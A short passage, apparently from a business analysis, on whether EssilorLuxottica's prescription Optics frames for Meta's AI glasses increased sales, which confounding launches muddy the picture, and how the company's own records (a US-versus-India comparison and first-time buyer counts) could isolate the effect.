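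The effect of the prescription design on sales is also hard to isolate, because other changes in the same quarter could have increased them. The Optics frames reached shops in April. AI glasses went on sale for the first time in Singapore that month and in Japan and South Korea in May, and Meta was moving the assistant to Muse Spark.

EssilorLuxottica could use its own records to get closer to an answer. The Optics frames were due to reach India later than the US, so the company could compare how the share of prescription orders changed in each country during the months when only American shops had them. It could also check how many Optics buyers had never owned AI glasses. If most had chosen the Scriber over a Gen 2 Wayfarer, the new frames would have improved the product for existing customers but done little to widen the market.
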